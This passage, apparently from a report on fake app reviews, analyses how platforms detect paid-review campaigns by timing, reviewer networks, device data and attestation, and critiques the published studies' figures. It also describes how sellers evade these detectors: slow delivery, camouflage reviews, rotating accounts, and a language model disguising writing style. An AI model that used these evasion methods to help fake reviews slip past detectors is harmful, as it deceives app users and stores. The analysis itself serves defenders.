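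The system links each pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen level and treats every connected set as a group. Two accounts that never act at the same time can therefore be in the same group if a chain of other accounts links them. This makes it harder for an operator to hide a group by staggering the accounts' schedules, but it could also pull in honest users. Facebook guarded against that with strict settings and a minimum group size of 200 accounts.

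In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples by hand to estimate its precision.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing Facebook apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
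| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing detectors for Page likes, Instagram follows and logins had missed 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught in those areas. Cao and colleagues did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many accounts SynchroTrap itself missed. Some of the samples behind the precision figures may have been very small. The paper traces the accounts in the app-install campaigns to malware (42.9%), fake accounts (28.6%), social engineering (21.4%) and other causes (7.1%). These percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, as they would be in a sample of 14.

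The number of accounts caught for Page likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month and then levelled off at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that operators had run short of accounts or paused their attacks, but the number would also have fallen if operators had learned to avoid the detector.

The paper also tries to prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object in a week without being grouped. The limit it derives is the number of ways to choose half of the week's time slots. In the paper's example, slots last one hour, so there are 168 of them and the limit is about 2 × 10^49 accounts. The true limit must be far lower, because the proof ignores how strict the similarity setting is, but the proven limit is too high to offer practical protection.

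*Erasing Labor with Labor* treated Google Play reviews as a stream of links between reviewers and apps, and searched that stream for small groups of links that appeared suddenly. It found highly significant lockstep among reviews raising the ratings of apps that pay people to install other apps, though its detection results are preliminary.

Facebook's settings would probably not suit an app store. The 23 sellers who revealed their Google Play accounts to Rahman and colleagues in 2018 each listed between 22 and 86 accounts, so a 200-account minimum would miss all of them unless several worked for the same customers. A store could lower the minimum, but it would then flag more honest users who matched by chance.

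Organic workers, who post the occasional paid review from their own phones, are even harder to catch this way. Carbunar notes in *SaTC CORE Small Deconstructing and Neutralizing Search Rank Fraud* that they break existing detectors' assumptions that a paid reviewer controls many accounts, posts in bursts and acts in lockstep.

### Farms that deliver slowly

The main evidence against timing detectors comes from an experiment with "like farms", which sell Facebook likes. *Paying for Likes?* (2014) first reported the experiment, and *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017) extended it. In March 2014 the researchers set up 13 empty Pages whose description asked people not to like them. They advertised five through Facebook and ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight from four farms, which never delivered two of the orders.

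Three farms delivered likes in bursts, many of them within two hours. One of these farms, AuthenticLikes, supplied likes from more than 700 accounts in four hours and then stopped. The fourth farm, BoostLikes, delivered 621 likes steadily over about 15 days, a pattern similar to that of the advertised Pages. BoostLikes also seems to have used its accounts less. Its accounts had liked a median of 63 Pages, compared with 34 for ordinary users and between 1,200 and 1,800 for the other farms' accounts.

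A month later, Facebook had closed one of the 621 BoostLikes accounts (0.2%) and 73 of the roughly 3,600 accounts from the other farms (about 2%). This suggests that BoostLikes, the slow farm, was safer, but closures are a poor measure of detection. When CopyCatch caught an account, Facebook removed some of its recent likes and blocked it from liking Pages for a month, and neither penalty counts as a closure.

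Ikram and colleagues conclude that slow farms can evade both CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because it tested neither system. Their timing data was not detailed enough to do so, so they used a general clustering algorithm that ignored time and sorted the accounts into two groups. For the farms that delivered in bursts, the algorithm had a precision of 86% to 98% and a recall of at least 99%.

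For BoostLikes, the algorithm put all 523 of the farm's accounts in the suspicious group, along with 588 of 606 ordinary accounts. Recall was 100%, but precision was 47%. The algorithm could not tell the farm's accounts from ordinary users, in part because both liked popular Pages such as *Fast & Furious* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Facebook could not have acted on such a result. The test doesn't show whether timing would have distinguished the two groups.

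Whether a detector catches a slow campaign would depend on the width of its time window. BoostLikes delivered about 41 likes a day, or fewer than two an hour, so a detector that matched actions within an hour would have linked few of its accounts. The CopyCatch example uses a week-long window and a limit of 19 accounts. At about 290 likes a week, BoostLikes would easily exceed that limit and be caught if the same accounts had already worked together on four other Pages. The accounts' short histories make such earlier cooperation less likely than at the other farms, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of delivering likes slowly from the benefit of using each account less.

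### What a slower schedule costs the seller

Cao and colleagues argue that accounts act together for economic reasons. Customers order a number of likes or reviews by a certain date. Sellers often rent computers by usage or use hijacked ones that could become unavailable at any time, so they have reason to finish quickly.

Suppose a seller has promised 250 reviews for one app, the average that sellers on Freelancer said they could supply. If the app gets four honest positive reviews a day and its fence is 14, the seller can add ten a day without causing a spike, so the order takes 25 days. A customer launching in a week would get only 70 in time. Under the example limit of 19 a week for accounts that have already worked together on four apps, the order would take 14 weeks. To finish sooner, the seller would have to spend money on accounts without that shared history. An AI agent that varied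 its posting times might make the schedule look more natural, but it would not help the seller deliver the reviews sooner.

A large seller can post slowly without reducing its total output, because its accounts can work on several orders at once. The limit on groups constrains the seller more, because every job that accounts do together restricts what they can do together later.

Buyers may have paid more for slow delivery. BoostLikes charged $190 for 1,000 likes from American users and promised them in 15 days. The other three farms charged between $59.95 and $95, and the two with a stated schedule promised delivery within three to five days. Part of the difference probably paid for better accounts, and the farms also varied in how many of the promised likes they delivered. Each like that arrived cost 31 cents from BoostLikes, 6 cents from AuthenticLikes and 30 cents from MammothSocials,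 another farm that delivered in bursts.

Some developers who buy fake reviews want to keep up an app's rating for years, which Google's emphasis on recent ratings encourages. They have no deadline, so they can accept a few reviews a day indefinitely, and a seller with enough accounts loses very little by supplying them this slowly.

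## Networks: accounts that keep reviewing the same apps

Posting reviews slowly makes a campaign's timing less conspicuous, but each review still adds the app to the account's history. If a seller uses the same accounts for its next client, the two apps will share reviewers, even when the jobs are a year apart.

### Measuring the overlap

Rahman and colleagues built *FairPlay* around the co-review graph, which links an app's reviewers to one another and weights each link by the number of apps both accounts have reviewed. Two strangers who reviewed the same weather app usually have few other apps in common, while two accounts from one review farm may have dozens.

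The weighted density of a group is the sum of its link weights divided by the number of pairs of reviewers, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n reviewers. If reviewers A and B have six apps in common, A and C have five, and B and C have seven, the weights add up to 18. There are three pairs, so the density is 6, which means the average pair has six apps in common.

*FairPlay* looks for groups with a density of at least 3. Checking every possible group would take too long, so it searches day by day, on the assumption that accounts hired for the same job post their reviews within days of each other. It starts a trial group from each of a day's reviews and keeps adding the reviewer with the most apps in common with the group, as long as the density stays at 3 or above. It keeps the densest trial group and tries to add reviewers from the next day. When it can't add anyone from that day, it records the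 group if it has at least three members, then starts again.

| Day | Reviewer | Apps in common with each member so far | Sum of weights | Pairs | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | | 18 | 3 | 6.0 | Group starts |
| 2 | D | 4, 3, 5 | 30 | 6 | 5.0 | Joins |
| 2 | E | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 34 | 10 | 3.4 | Joins |
| 3 | F | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 39 | 15 | 2.6 | Stays out |

E joins despite having only one app in common with anyone, because the others have so many in common with each other that the average stays high. This can happen on a much larger scale. *FairPlay* found a group of 37 reviewers on one weather app in which every pair had at least 115 apps in common. Under the rule as published, at least 189 people with no apps in common with anyone could join that group before its density fell below 3. This matters little if a store only wants to know whether the app bought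 reviews, but a store that punished every member of the group could punish many innocent people.

Searching day by day also loses part of the network's advantage over timing detectors. If a seller's accounts post so far apart that days with only honest reviews fall between them, the search never groups them, no matter how many apps they have in common. Searching all the app's reviewers at once would avoid this problem.

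### How well FairPlay worked

Between October 2014 and May 2015, Rahman and colleagues recorded the details of 87,223 newly released Google Play apps twice a week, collecting 2.9 million reviews. *FairPlay* turns each app's record into 28 measurements covering its dense groups, the words in its reviews, its install counts and the permissions it requests. The researchers trained it on 201 apps they had found through 15 known fraud accounts and on 200 benign apps. The best version was 97.7% accurate, wrongly flagging about two benign apps and missing seven fraudulent ones. They did not report the accuracy of the co-review graph alone.

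Both sets of apps were easy to classify. The 15 accounts had posted 1,969 reviews on the 201 apps, so on average each account had reviewed about 131 of them, or nearly two thirds. The benign apps came from developers with Google's "top developer" status, and the researchers had investigated 601 candidates by hand to find 200 they were sure of. The false-positive rate of 1% therefore applies to the apps a store is least likely to suspect. Even for those apps, two errors in 200 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%.

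The researchers then ran *FairPlay* on 1,600 ordinary apps, and it flagged 372 (23%). A 1% false-positive rate would account for at most 16 of these. Either more than a fifth of the apps had bought reviews, or *FairPlay* made many more mistakes on ordinary apps than on reputable ones. Rahman and colleagues point out that 93% of the flagged apps had at least one dense group, but this isn't independent evidence because *FairPlay* had used those groups to flag them.

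Their result for malware has the same problem. *FairPlay* flagged between 61% and 76% of 212 malicious apps as fraudulent, depending on the version. The researchers took this as confirmation that malware makers often buy reviews. They may well be right, but a system that has learned to tell disreputable apps from those of well-known media companies might flag malware whether or not anyone had bought reviews for it.

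### From groups to sellers

Clients often hire several sellers for one app, so a detector may find a mixture of their accounts. In 2018 Rahman and colleagues presented Dolos, which tries to separate and identify the sellers. It splits an app's co-review graph in two by cutting the links with the smallest total weight. It then compares densities, where density is the share of all possible sets of three accounts in which all three are linked. If each part is denser than the whole and the whole's density is below 50%, Dolos accepts the split and repeats the process on each part.

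Suppose two sellers have ten accounts each, with every account linked to all the others from the same seller and to none from the other. Of the 1,140 possible sets of three accounts, 240 are fully linked, so the density is 0.21. Each seller's accounts have a density of 1 on their own, so Dolos separates the two groups. It would not separate a seller with 30 such accounts from one with five, because their combined density is already 0.62.

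Dolos then compares each group's writing style, including its punctuation and spelling mistakes, with that of 23 known sellers and picks the closest match. It identified the right seller for 95% of 1,690 sets of reviews, compared with about 4% for guessing. However, all the reviews in the test came from those 23 sellers, and Dolos would have attributed a new seller's reviews to whichever of them wrote most similarly. The test also used only the 640 apps with the largest share of reviews from the sellers' accounts, which was at least 51% for half of the apps. A language model could defeat the style comparison by disguising a seller's style, but it would not affect the grouping, which uses no text.

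Dolos found at least one suspicious group of five or more accounts on 1,056 (8%) of 13,087 randomly chosen Google Play apps. Rahman and colleagues examined the 231 apps that had a group in which every account was linked to every other. Accounts belonging to the 23 known sellers had reviewed 169 of these apps. On 223 of the 231, several accounts had posted identical text, and these duplicates made up a quarter of all the reviews. This is better evidence than *FairPlay*'s, because Dolos had not used the text to find the groups. But the researchers report no duplicate rate for ordinary apps, which also get identical reviews because many people write short phrases like "great app".

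*Erasing Labor with Labor* also used matching text to check its results. It covered 60 apps that reward people for installing other apps. Of the 50 most suspicious clusters of reviews that raised an app's rating, 47 contained near-identical pairs, and 1,687 of the 4,717 reviews belonged to at least one pair. In the 50 most suspicious clusters of reviews that lowered ratings, only 10% did.

These numbers are weak evidence about networks. The matching reviews were at most three or four words long, such as "good app" and "very good app", and a pair that short is likely to occur by chance in a cluster of 94 reviews, the average size. Although the study was meant to find lockstep, its method compared the number of reviews an app received in one period with the number in the next, which is closer to burst detection. The network would have been sparse anyway, because 301,188 reviewers had posted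 only 319,198 reviews on the 60 apps, and ordinary people who rate an app once for a reward leave little overlap to measure.

Studies of Amazon reviews provide stronger independent evidence. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, looked for clusters of products with reviewers in common instead of clusters of accounts. They argue that these clusters form because many sellers use the same pool of reviewers, and that sellers who buy reviews would struggle to avoid them. Of 65,000 home and kitchen products, the method flagged about 1,500, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Overgoor and Tosyali, in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, compared the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews their method found with products seen in Facebook groups where brokers recruit reviewers, and 87 matched. The top 100 are the clearest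 cases, but the evidence from the Facebook groups doesn't depend on the network analysis.

### Camouflage

A seller can try to make its accounts look normal by having them also post unpaid reviews, usually of popular apps. This tactic, which researchers call camouflage, works against a detector that measures the share of an account's reviews that went to suspicious apps. For example, adding ten reviews of popular apps to an account with ten paid reviews lowers that share from 100% to 50%.

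Fake accounts cannot reduce the density *FairPlay* measures by reviewing extra apps as camouflage, because extra reviews never reduce the number of apps two accounts have both reviewed. But *FairPlay* gives a shared review of Facebook the same weight as a shared review of an obscure flashlight app, even though millions of honest people have reviewed Facebook.

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) solves both problems by giving less weight to reviews of popular apps. It uses a network that links accounts to the apps they reviewed. A review of an app with *d* total reviews has a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5). The score of a group of accounts and apps is the total weight of the reviews linking them, divided by the combined number of accounts and apps.

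Suppose ten accounts have all reviewed the same ten client apps, and each app has 20 reviews in total. Each of the 100 fake reviews has a weight of 1/ln 25, or 0.311, so the score of the group of ten accounts and ten apps is 31.1 ÷ 20 = 1.55. If the accounts also review a popular app with 10,000 reviews, this score stays the same because the weights of the original reviews depend only on the client apps' totals. Adding the popular app to the group would lower the score to 1.53, so the highest-scoring group still excludes it. Hooi and colleagues prove that no amount of camouflage can lower a group's score if the weights depend only on the apps' totals. If the weights depended on how many reviews each account had written, the seller could lower them by posting more reviews.

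FRAUDAR starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes whichever account or app leaves the remaining set with the highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring set from any step, which provably scores at least half as high as the best possible set.

FRAUDAR was tested on a sample of Amazon reviews covering 2,000 users and 2,000 products, in which 200 fake accounts and 200 client products were hidden. Even when half of each fake account's reviews were camouflage, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 once each account had reviewed at least eight of the 200 client products (4%). SpokEn, an earlier method, reached at most 0.9, and only when the attacks were denser and had no camouflage. The test was fairly easy, because ordinary users in the sample had reviewed an average of just over one product each.

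On a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that each followed, on average, 68% of the same 4,313 accounts. Checkers who did not know which accounts FRAUDAR had selected judged 57% of a sample of these followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. They found no sign of fraud in the remaining 43% of the sample.

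A seller can still lower its score by spreading jobs over more accounts. Ban, Huang and colleagues (2018) argue in *FraudTrap* that this defeats FRAUDAR, and that sellers can afford it because accounts are easy to buy on the black market. They measure the similarity between two apps by dividing the number of reviewers the apps share by the number who reviewed either. If one app has 40 reviewers, another has 30 and they share 20, then 50 accounts reviewed at least one of them, and the similarity is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. A seller that rotates its accounts may leave relatively few links between accounts and apps, while its clients' apps still have similar sets of reviewers.

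Comparing apps does not help if each account works for only one client. A seller that owes 250 reviews to each of ten clients needs 250 accounts if it reuses them all and 2,500 if it reuses none. *FairPlay* and *FraudTrap* therefore disagree about the price of an account, which neither measures well. *FraudTrap*'s claim that accounts are cheap covers online platforms in general, but an account on Google Play also needs a phone and an install.

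### What graph neural networks add

*FairPlay* and FRAUDAR use formulas that their designers chose. A graph neural network instead learns from labelled examples which patterns matter. It represents each account and product as a list of numbers. In each round, it updates each account's list using the lists of the products that account reviewed, and each product's list using its reviewers' lists. After two rounds, an account's list reflects the other accounts that reviewed the same products.

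Network analysis can catch accounts that a fixed rule would miss. *Camouflage is NOT easy* describes a system for Tencent's app store that starts from a small set of known fake accounts and looks for others in similar positions in the network. Its precision was above 0.95, but precision doesn't measure how many fake accounts it missed.

However, mixing in information from neighbours also makes detectors vulnerable to camouflage. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) explains that a fake account can appear less suspicious by connecting to many honest ones. Some later systems remove links between accounts that seem too different. When *CAMERA* (2026) tested such systems, they did well on data from Reddit but poorly on data from Instagram and elsewhere.

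*Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for networks that change as new products appear. The system scores each account on how varied its neighbours are and how much the links around it repeat the same structure at different scales. It then learns how much weight to give each neighbour, based partly on these scores and on the time between the accounts' actions.

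Their Amazon data covered 701,731 reviews of 35,593 products by 50,253 reviewers. They also used data from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, treating videos as products and likes and comments as reviews. They report 89.8% accuracy on Amazon and 88.3% on Xiaohongshu. These figures probably do not describe the whole datasets, because they are identical to those given for products with more than 200 reviews, and accuracy was lower on products with fewer.

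The table compares the new system on Amazon with two existing ones, a basic graph neural network (GCN) and one that tracks changes over time (TGN).

| Reviews per product | GCN, F1 / AUC | TGN, F1 / AUC | New system, F1 / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.730 / 0.785 | 0.720 / 0.810 | 0.724 / 0.835 |
| 50 to 200 | 0.800 / 0.845 | 0.804 / 0.870 | 0.794 / 0.885 |
| Over 200 | 0.879 / 0.915 | 0.880 / 0.930 | 0.872 / 0.945 |

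Zhang and colleagues write that their system has the highest F1 at every size on Amazon, but in their own figures the basic network has a higher F1 each time. Their system does have the best AUC at every size, and also the highest accuracy at the cutoff used to flag accounts. All three systems do much worse on products with few reviews, such as newly launched apps, and developers have the most reason to buy reviews at launch.

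These scores are also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided which reviewers were fake. Before training, they removed reviewers with fewer than three reviews, reasoning that these were less likely to belong to review groups. That excludes accounts that a seller uses once or twice and then abandons, which are the hardest for any network method to catch.

A store could not simply apply a system trained elsewhere to its own reviews. Zhang and colleagues trained their system on Amazon and tested it on Yelp, where its F1 was 0.784. Extra training on 5% of Yelp's labels raised that to 0.821. On Xiaohongshu, with no text and no extra training, its F1 was only 0.658.

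### Innocent groups

Honest reviewers also form dense groups. Rahman and colleagues ran Dolos on 219 apps they had checked by hand and considered honest, and it found at least one group of five or more accounts on about 30% of them. The densest group had more than ten accounts on only 7% of the honest apps, compared with 80% of the fraudulent ones. The largest had 21 accounts on an honest app and 220 on a fraudulent one. The biggest groups on honest apps consisted of people who had reviewed popular apps, such as those of Google, Yahoo and Facebook, or who shared an interest in games or social apps.

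A minimum group size would therefore remove most of these false alarms, but it would also miss some fraudulent apps, since the densest group on about a fifth of them had ten accounts or fewer.

Fans of a single developer are harder to distinguish from fake accounts. If 30 people have each reviewed all eight games from a small studio, every pair of them shares at least eight apps, well above *FairPlay*'s threshold of 3. FRAUDAR would do no better if the games were obscure, because it scores a group higher when its apps have fewer reviews. With 40 reviews per game, the fans and games would score 1.66, higher than the ten fake accounts in the example above. With 500 reviews per game, they would score 1.01.

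One possible test is whether a group of accounts has reviewed apps by unrelated developers. A farm with many clients should have, while fans stick to one developer. But Dolos also found many groups that reviewed almost nothing except one developer's apps. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the developers or their employees created those accounts. They may be right, but they offer no evidence that would rule out fans. *FairPlay* also treats a review as less likely to be genuine if the reviewer has a history of reviewing one developer's apps.

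In a small language market, users can review many of the same apps by chance rather than out of loyalty. Suppose only 40 apps exist in a language, and keen users each review 12 of them at random. The average pair will have 12 × 12 ÷ 40 = 3.6 apps in common, enough for *FairPlay* to classify them as a dense group if they post on the same day. With 4,000 apps, the average would be 0.036. A fixed threshold would therefore be unfair to users in small markets, and a store would do better to compare each pair's overlap with the overlap expected by chance in that language and category.

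That correction would not help the studio's fans, because they review far more of the same apps than chance would predict. Thirty fans and a developer with thirty fake accounts can leave the same network of reviews. To tell them apart, a store would need evidence of how many people are using the accounts.

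## Devices and connections: many accounts behind one phone

The phones behind the accounts can supply that evidence. Thirty fans of a small studio will normally use about thirty phones, while a developer may run thirty fake accounts from one or two. Outsiders cannot see which phone a review came from, but a store can, because its app handles the login, the install and the review.

The most detailed public data comes from RacketStore, the app that Hernandez and colleagues asked paid reviewers and ordinary users to keep on their Android phones.

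### What RacketStore recorded

Between October 2019 and April 2020, participants earned $1 for installing RacketStore and 20 cents for each day they kept it. With their consent, the app recorded the app on the screen every five seconds and the accounts on the phone every two minutes. The researchers then collected the reviews those accounts had posted on Google Play. Some paid reviewers reinstalled RacketStore to collect the fee again, and others shared phones, so its 943 installs came from 803 phones. Paid reviewers used 580 of the phones and ordinary users used 223.

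| Per phone | Paid reviewers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail accounts, median | 21 | 2 |
| Gmail accounts, maximum | 163 | 10 |
| Reviews posted, mean | 208.91 | 1.91 |
| Installed apps, mean | 77.56 | 65.45 |
| Installed apps reviewed from the phone, mean | 40.51 | 0.70 |
| Days from install to review, mean | 10.4 | 85.1 |
| Days from install to review, median | 5.0 | 21.9 |

Paid reviewers' phones had an average of 28.87 Gmail accounts. A store that flagged every phone with more than ten accounts would have caught over half of the paid reviewers' phones and no ordinary ones. It would have missed the smallest operators, whose phones can have as few accounts as a family's phone. Six of the paid reviewers who answered follow-up questions said they owned between one and four accounts, and one of them said the second of their two accounts belonged to their mother.

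The two groups had similar numbers of apps on their phones, probably because storage limits everyone. But paid reviewers had reviewed about half of their apps, and ordinary users about one in a hundred. Paid reviewers also wrote their reviews sooner, posting 13,376 of 40,397 within a day of installing the app, while ordinary users posted four of 35 that quickly. Thirty-five reviews are weak evidence of how long ordinary users wait, but the difference in how many reviews the two groups wrote is too large to be due to chance.

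### Two classifiers and their scores

Hernandez and colleagues built one classifier to detect whether someone had installed a particular app to promote it or to use it. Its inputs include how many accounts on the phone reviewed the app, how long they waited to review it, and whether anyone opened the app on more than one day. The best version used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its precision was 99.78% and its recall 99.67%, for an F1 of 99.72%.

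The test left out most of the difficult cases. The researchers labelled an app as promoted only if they had seen it advertised in the Facebook groups and found it on at least five paid reviewers' phones and no ordinary phones. They labelled an app as personal only if it had at least 15,000 reviews and was on at least one ordinary phone but no paid reviewer's phone. A small honest app with 200 reviews fits neither label, and an app that buys reviews but also has real users may fit neither.

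These rules also meant that every promoted example came from a paid reviewer's phone and every personal example from an ordinary one. The classifier could therefore have scored well by recognizing the phone instead of the way its owner used the app. One of its measurements was the number of records the phone sent to the researchers each day, which is not specific to any app.

The F1 score is also less impressive because the test had 2,994 promoted examples and only 345 personal ones. A classifier that labeled every example promoted would have had an F1 of 94.6%. When the researchers oversampled the personal examples to balance the groups, the false-positive rate was 1.94%.

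A second classifier labels whole phones. Its most useful measurements were the number of apps the phone's accounts had reviewed, the share of apps that the first classifier flagged, the number of apps in a "stopped" state, and the average number of reviews per account. The researchers tested it on the 178 paid reviewers' phones and 88 ordinary phones that had sent at least two days of data. Precision was 96.81%, recall 93.81%, F1 95.29% and the false-positive rate 1.41%.

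The sample was small and came mostly from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, which accounted for 96% of the paid reviewers' phones and 92% of the ordinary ones. Hernandez and colleagues don't claim that the results apply elsewhere. In a country where people routinely review the apps they use, ordinary phones might look more suspicious than those in this sample.

### When most phones are honest

Two thirds of the phones in that test belonged to paid reviewers. On a real store the share must be far lower, though nobody has measured it. The table applies the reported recall and false-positive rate to 100,000 phones.

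| Share belonging to paid reviewers | Paid reviewers' phones flagged | Ordinary phones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,381 | 1,269 | 88% |
| 1% | 938 | 1,396 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,409 | 6% |

If 1% of 100,000 phones belong to paid reviewers, the classifier catches 938 of those 1,000. It also wrongly flags 1.41% of the other 99,000, or 1,396 phones. Only about 40% of the 2,334 flagged phones belong to paid reviewers, so a store that banned every flagged phone would mostly punish honest people.

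The real result might be worse, because the false-positive rate of 1.41% amounts to one error among 88 ordinary phones, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 6%. The reported precision also implies a higher rate. Catching 167 of the 178 paid reviewers' phones with a precision of 96.81% means wrongly flagging five or six ordinary phones, or about 6% of the 88. If the test also counted the artificial examples that the researchers generated to balance the groups, the rate would be about 3%. At 6%, only about 14% of the flagged phones in the middle row would belong to paid reviewers.

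A store that wants to clean up ratings has an easier task, because paid reviewers post so much more than ordinary users. If the 938 paid reviewers' phones posted 209 reviews each and the 1,396 wrongly flagged phones posted two each, nearly 99% of the reviews from flagged phones would come from paid reviewers. Even if every wrongly flagged phone had posted 36 reviews, the most from any ordinary phone in the study, the share would be about 80%. So the same flag could be far too unreliable for banning people but good enough for giving their reviews less weight. But some of a paid reviewer's reviews may be sincere, and the store would discount those too.

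### Paid reviewers who also use their phones

Hernandez and colleagues got their 69% figure for organic workers from this test, in which 123 of the 178 paid reviewers' phones had at least one app that the first classifier labeled personal.

That is a lenient standard. If all 78 apps on a phone were promoted and the classifier mislabeled 0.33% of promoted apps as personal, there would be a 23% chance that it mislabeled at least one of them. Its training data also included no personal apps from paid reviewers' phones. But the researchers checked some of these phones by hand and found convincing signs of everyday life, such as a train-ticket app that the owner opened at similar times on several days and music apps that played daily.

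Many of these phones resembled ordinary ones in how many apps their owners opened, installed and removed each day. They were easier to distinguish by how their owners treated the promoted apps. An organic worker installs such an app because a job requires it, reviews it within days, and has no reason to open it again. Android keeps a newly installed app in a stopped state until someone opens it, so a phone with dozens of stopped apps probably has dozens that nobody has opened. People can also stop apps by hand, but eight of the paid reviewers said they never did.

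The remaining 55 phones, which seemed to exist only for promotion, had a median of 31 Gmail accounts and 23 stopped apps.

A paid reviewer could hide these signs by waiting longer, keeping promoted apps installed, using them regularly and posting from fewer accounts. Hernandez and colleagues argue that this would reduce profits and expose personal phones for longer to malware, which already worried several of their participants.

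### What sellers say about their phones

Some sellers claim to take these precautions already. In 2018, Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 men who sold app promotion, most of them in Bangladesh, for *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play*. Fourteen said they waited, opened the app or used it before posting a review. Those who gave a time usually mentioned a few minutes of use. The sellers may have exaggerated their care, and RacketStore's records from other paid reviewers about a year later suggest that many people in the trade skipped these precautions.

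Their accounts of their equipment varied enormously.

| Team | Accounts | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 3,000 | 1,000 phones |
| 40 people | 15,000 | 300 phones |
| 13 people | 80,000 | 13 phones and 13 laptops |
| 150 people organizing organic workers | 15,000 | The workers' own phones |

The team with 1,000 phones said it employed staff to charge each one every two or three days. Another seller ran a phone repair shop and posted reviews from his customers' phones while he had them.

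Rahman and colleagues could not confirm most of this, but they checked which devices sellers used. Another 39 sellers revealed 1,164 of their accounts, and a flaw in Google's site exposed the phone models behind 9,942 of their reviews. The reviews came from 344 models, and 46% were posted from cheap models released more than 18 months earlier. Six sellers posted only from devices that Google listed as unknown, a category that included its website and some emulators (programs that imitate a phone on a computer).

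The interviews also allow a rough estimate of the cost of not reusing accounts. Two sellers charged $8 and $10 for a review from an account that posts once and then stops, about $6 to $8 more than the $2.16 average across all 18 sellers. At that rate, a seller who owed 250 reviews to each of ten clients would have to charge them $15,000 to $20,000 more in total. Bulk accounts must cost much less, though, because one seller claimed to have bought 47,000 of them.

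Rahman and colleagues recommend letting each phone post only one review of an app, however many accounts it has. Two sellers said reviews had been deleted because the same phone was reused for the same app, which suggests Google was already checking for this. But another seller said such reviews sometimes stayed up.

With 29 accounts on each phone, a seller needs nine phones to post 250 reviews of one app. Under the proposed rule of one review per app from each device, it would need 250 phones. The seller could reuse them for other clients, so the cost per review would rise by a smaller factor than the number of phones. An average phone in the RacketStore study posted 209 reviews across 41 apps. If a used phone costs $50, that is 24 cents a review, or $1.22 if the phone could review each app only once. The rule would also stop two family members who share a tablet from both reviewing the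 same game.

### What device attestation proves

Rules about phones don't work if one laptop can pretend to be fifty of them. Device attestation is meant to prevent this by providing a cryptographic statement from the phone's hardware or operating system that the device and app are genuine.

Google's version is called Play Integrity. An app requests a verdict at an important moment, such as a login, and the developer's server decides how to respond. On Android 13 and later, the verdicts depend on a key that Google places in the phone's secure hardware. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains what the verdicts have meant since May 2025.

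| Verdict | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | The check ran on a physical Android device, possibly with an altered operating system |
| Device integrity | The device is a certified model running its manufacturer's certified system, with protection against replacing that system switched on |
| Strong integrity | Everything in the previous row, and the device has had security updates in the past year |

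A phone that earns only the basic verdict might be relaying requests for a virtual copy of Android running elsewhere. Requiring the strong verdict would exclude many of the old, cheap phones that sellers favour, but it would also exclude honest people who own similar phones. Google estimated that its new update requirement would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%.

Apple's App Attest gives an app a key tied to the phone's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Apple vouches for the key, and the app signs its requests with it. The developer's server can then check that the requests come from an unmodified copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, someone who modifies the operating system might get around the check, but this is difficult and unlikely to be a source of widespread fraud.

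Two hundred real phones on a rack, each running its original operating system and a genuine copy of the store's app, pass all of these tests. Attestation doesn't show who is using a phone, how many people the accounts on it represent, or whether any of them has used the app under review. It does force the operator to buy real phones, but the team with 1,000 phones had already bought them.

The companies also offer ways to detect device reuse. App Attest estimates how many keys an app has attested on one device in the past 30 days. According to an answer in the Apple developer forum thread *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a high count helps reveal a phone that supplies attestations to illegitimate copies of an app on other devices. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) calls such a phone a broker. The count would not expose a farm in which each phone supplies attestations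 only for its own copy of the app. It rises with the number of accounts only if the app creates a new key for each account.

Google's device recall tool lets a developer attach three yes-or-no values to a phone, for instance to mark it as one used to create accounts for abuse. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* says the values survive a factory reset and last for three years after the developer last reads or changes them. Apple stores two such values per device. A farm can't make a marked phone look new by wiping it, so each ban can force it to replace a phone. If the farm sells the marked phone, the mark stays on it for the next owner, so Google suggests that developers ignore or clear old values.

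Elliott and Lynch (2025), both Google product managers, report in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorized use on average than other apps. The checks may not account for the whole difference, since developers who adopt them probably take other precautions too. The 80% figure also doesn't measure fake reviews. Google and Apple describe these tools as services for developers protecting their own apps, so it is unclear how much either store relies on them when accepting reviews.

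Germany's interior ministry was more doubtful when it assessed attestation for a digital wallet. Its *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* says it is unclear how Google's servers reach their verdicts, and that people who modify Android phones often use leaked attestation keys to target the system.

### What the connection adds

A store also sees each review's IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection it was posted from. Thirty accounts that always post from one home connection probably belong to one household. Acting against addresses can also work well, as Facebook found with the services that traded fake likes.

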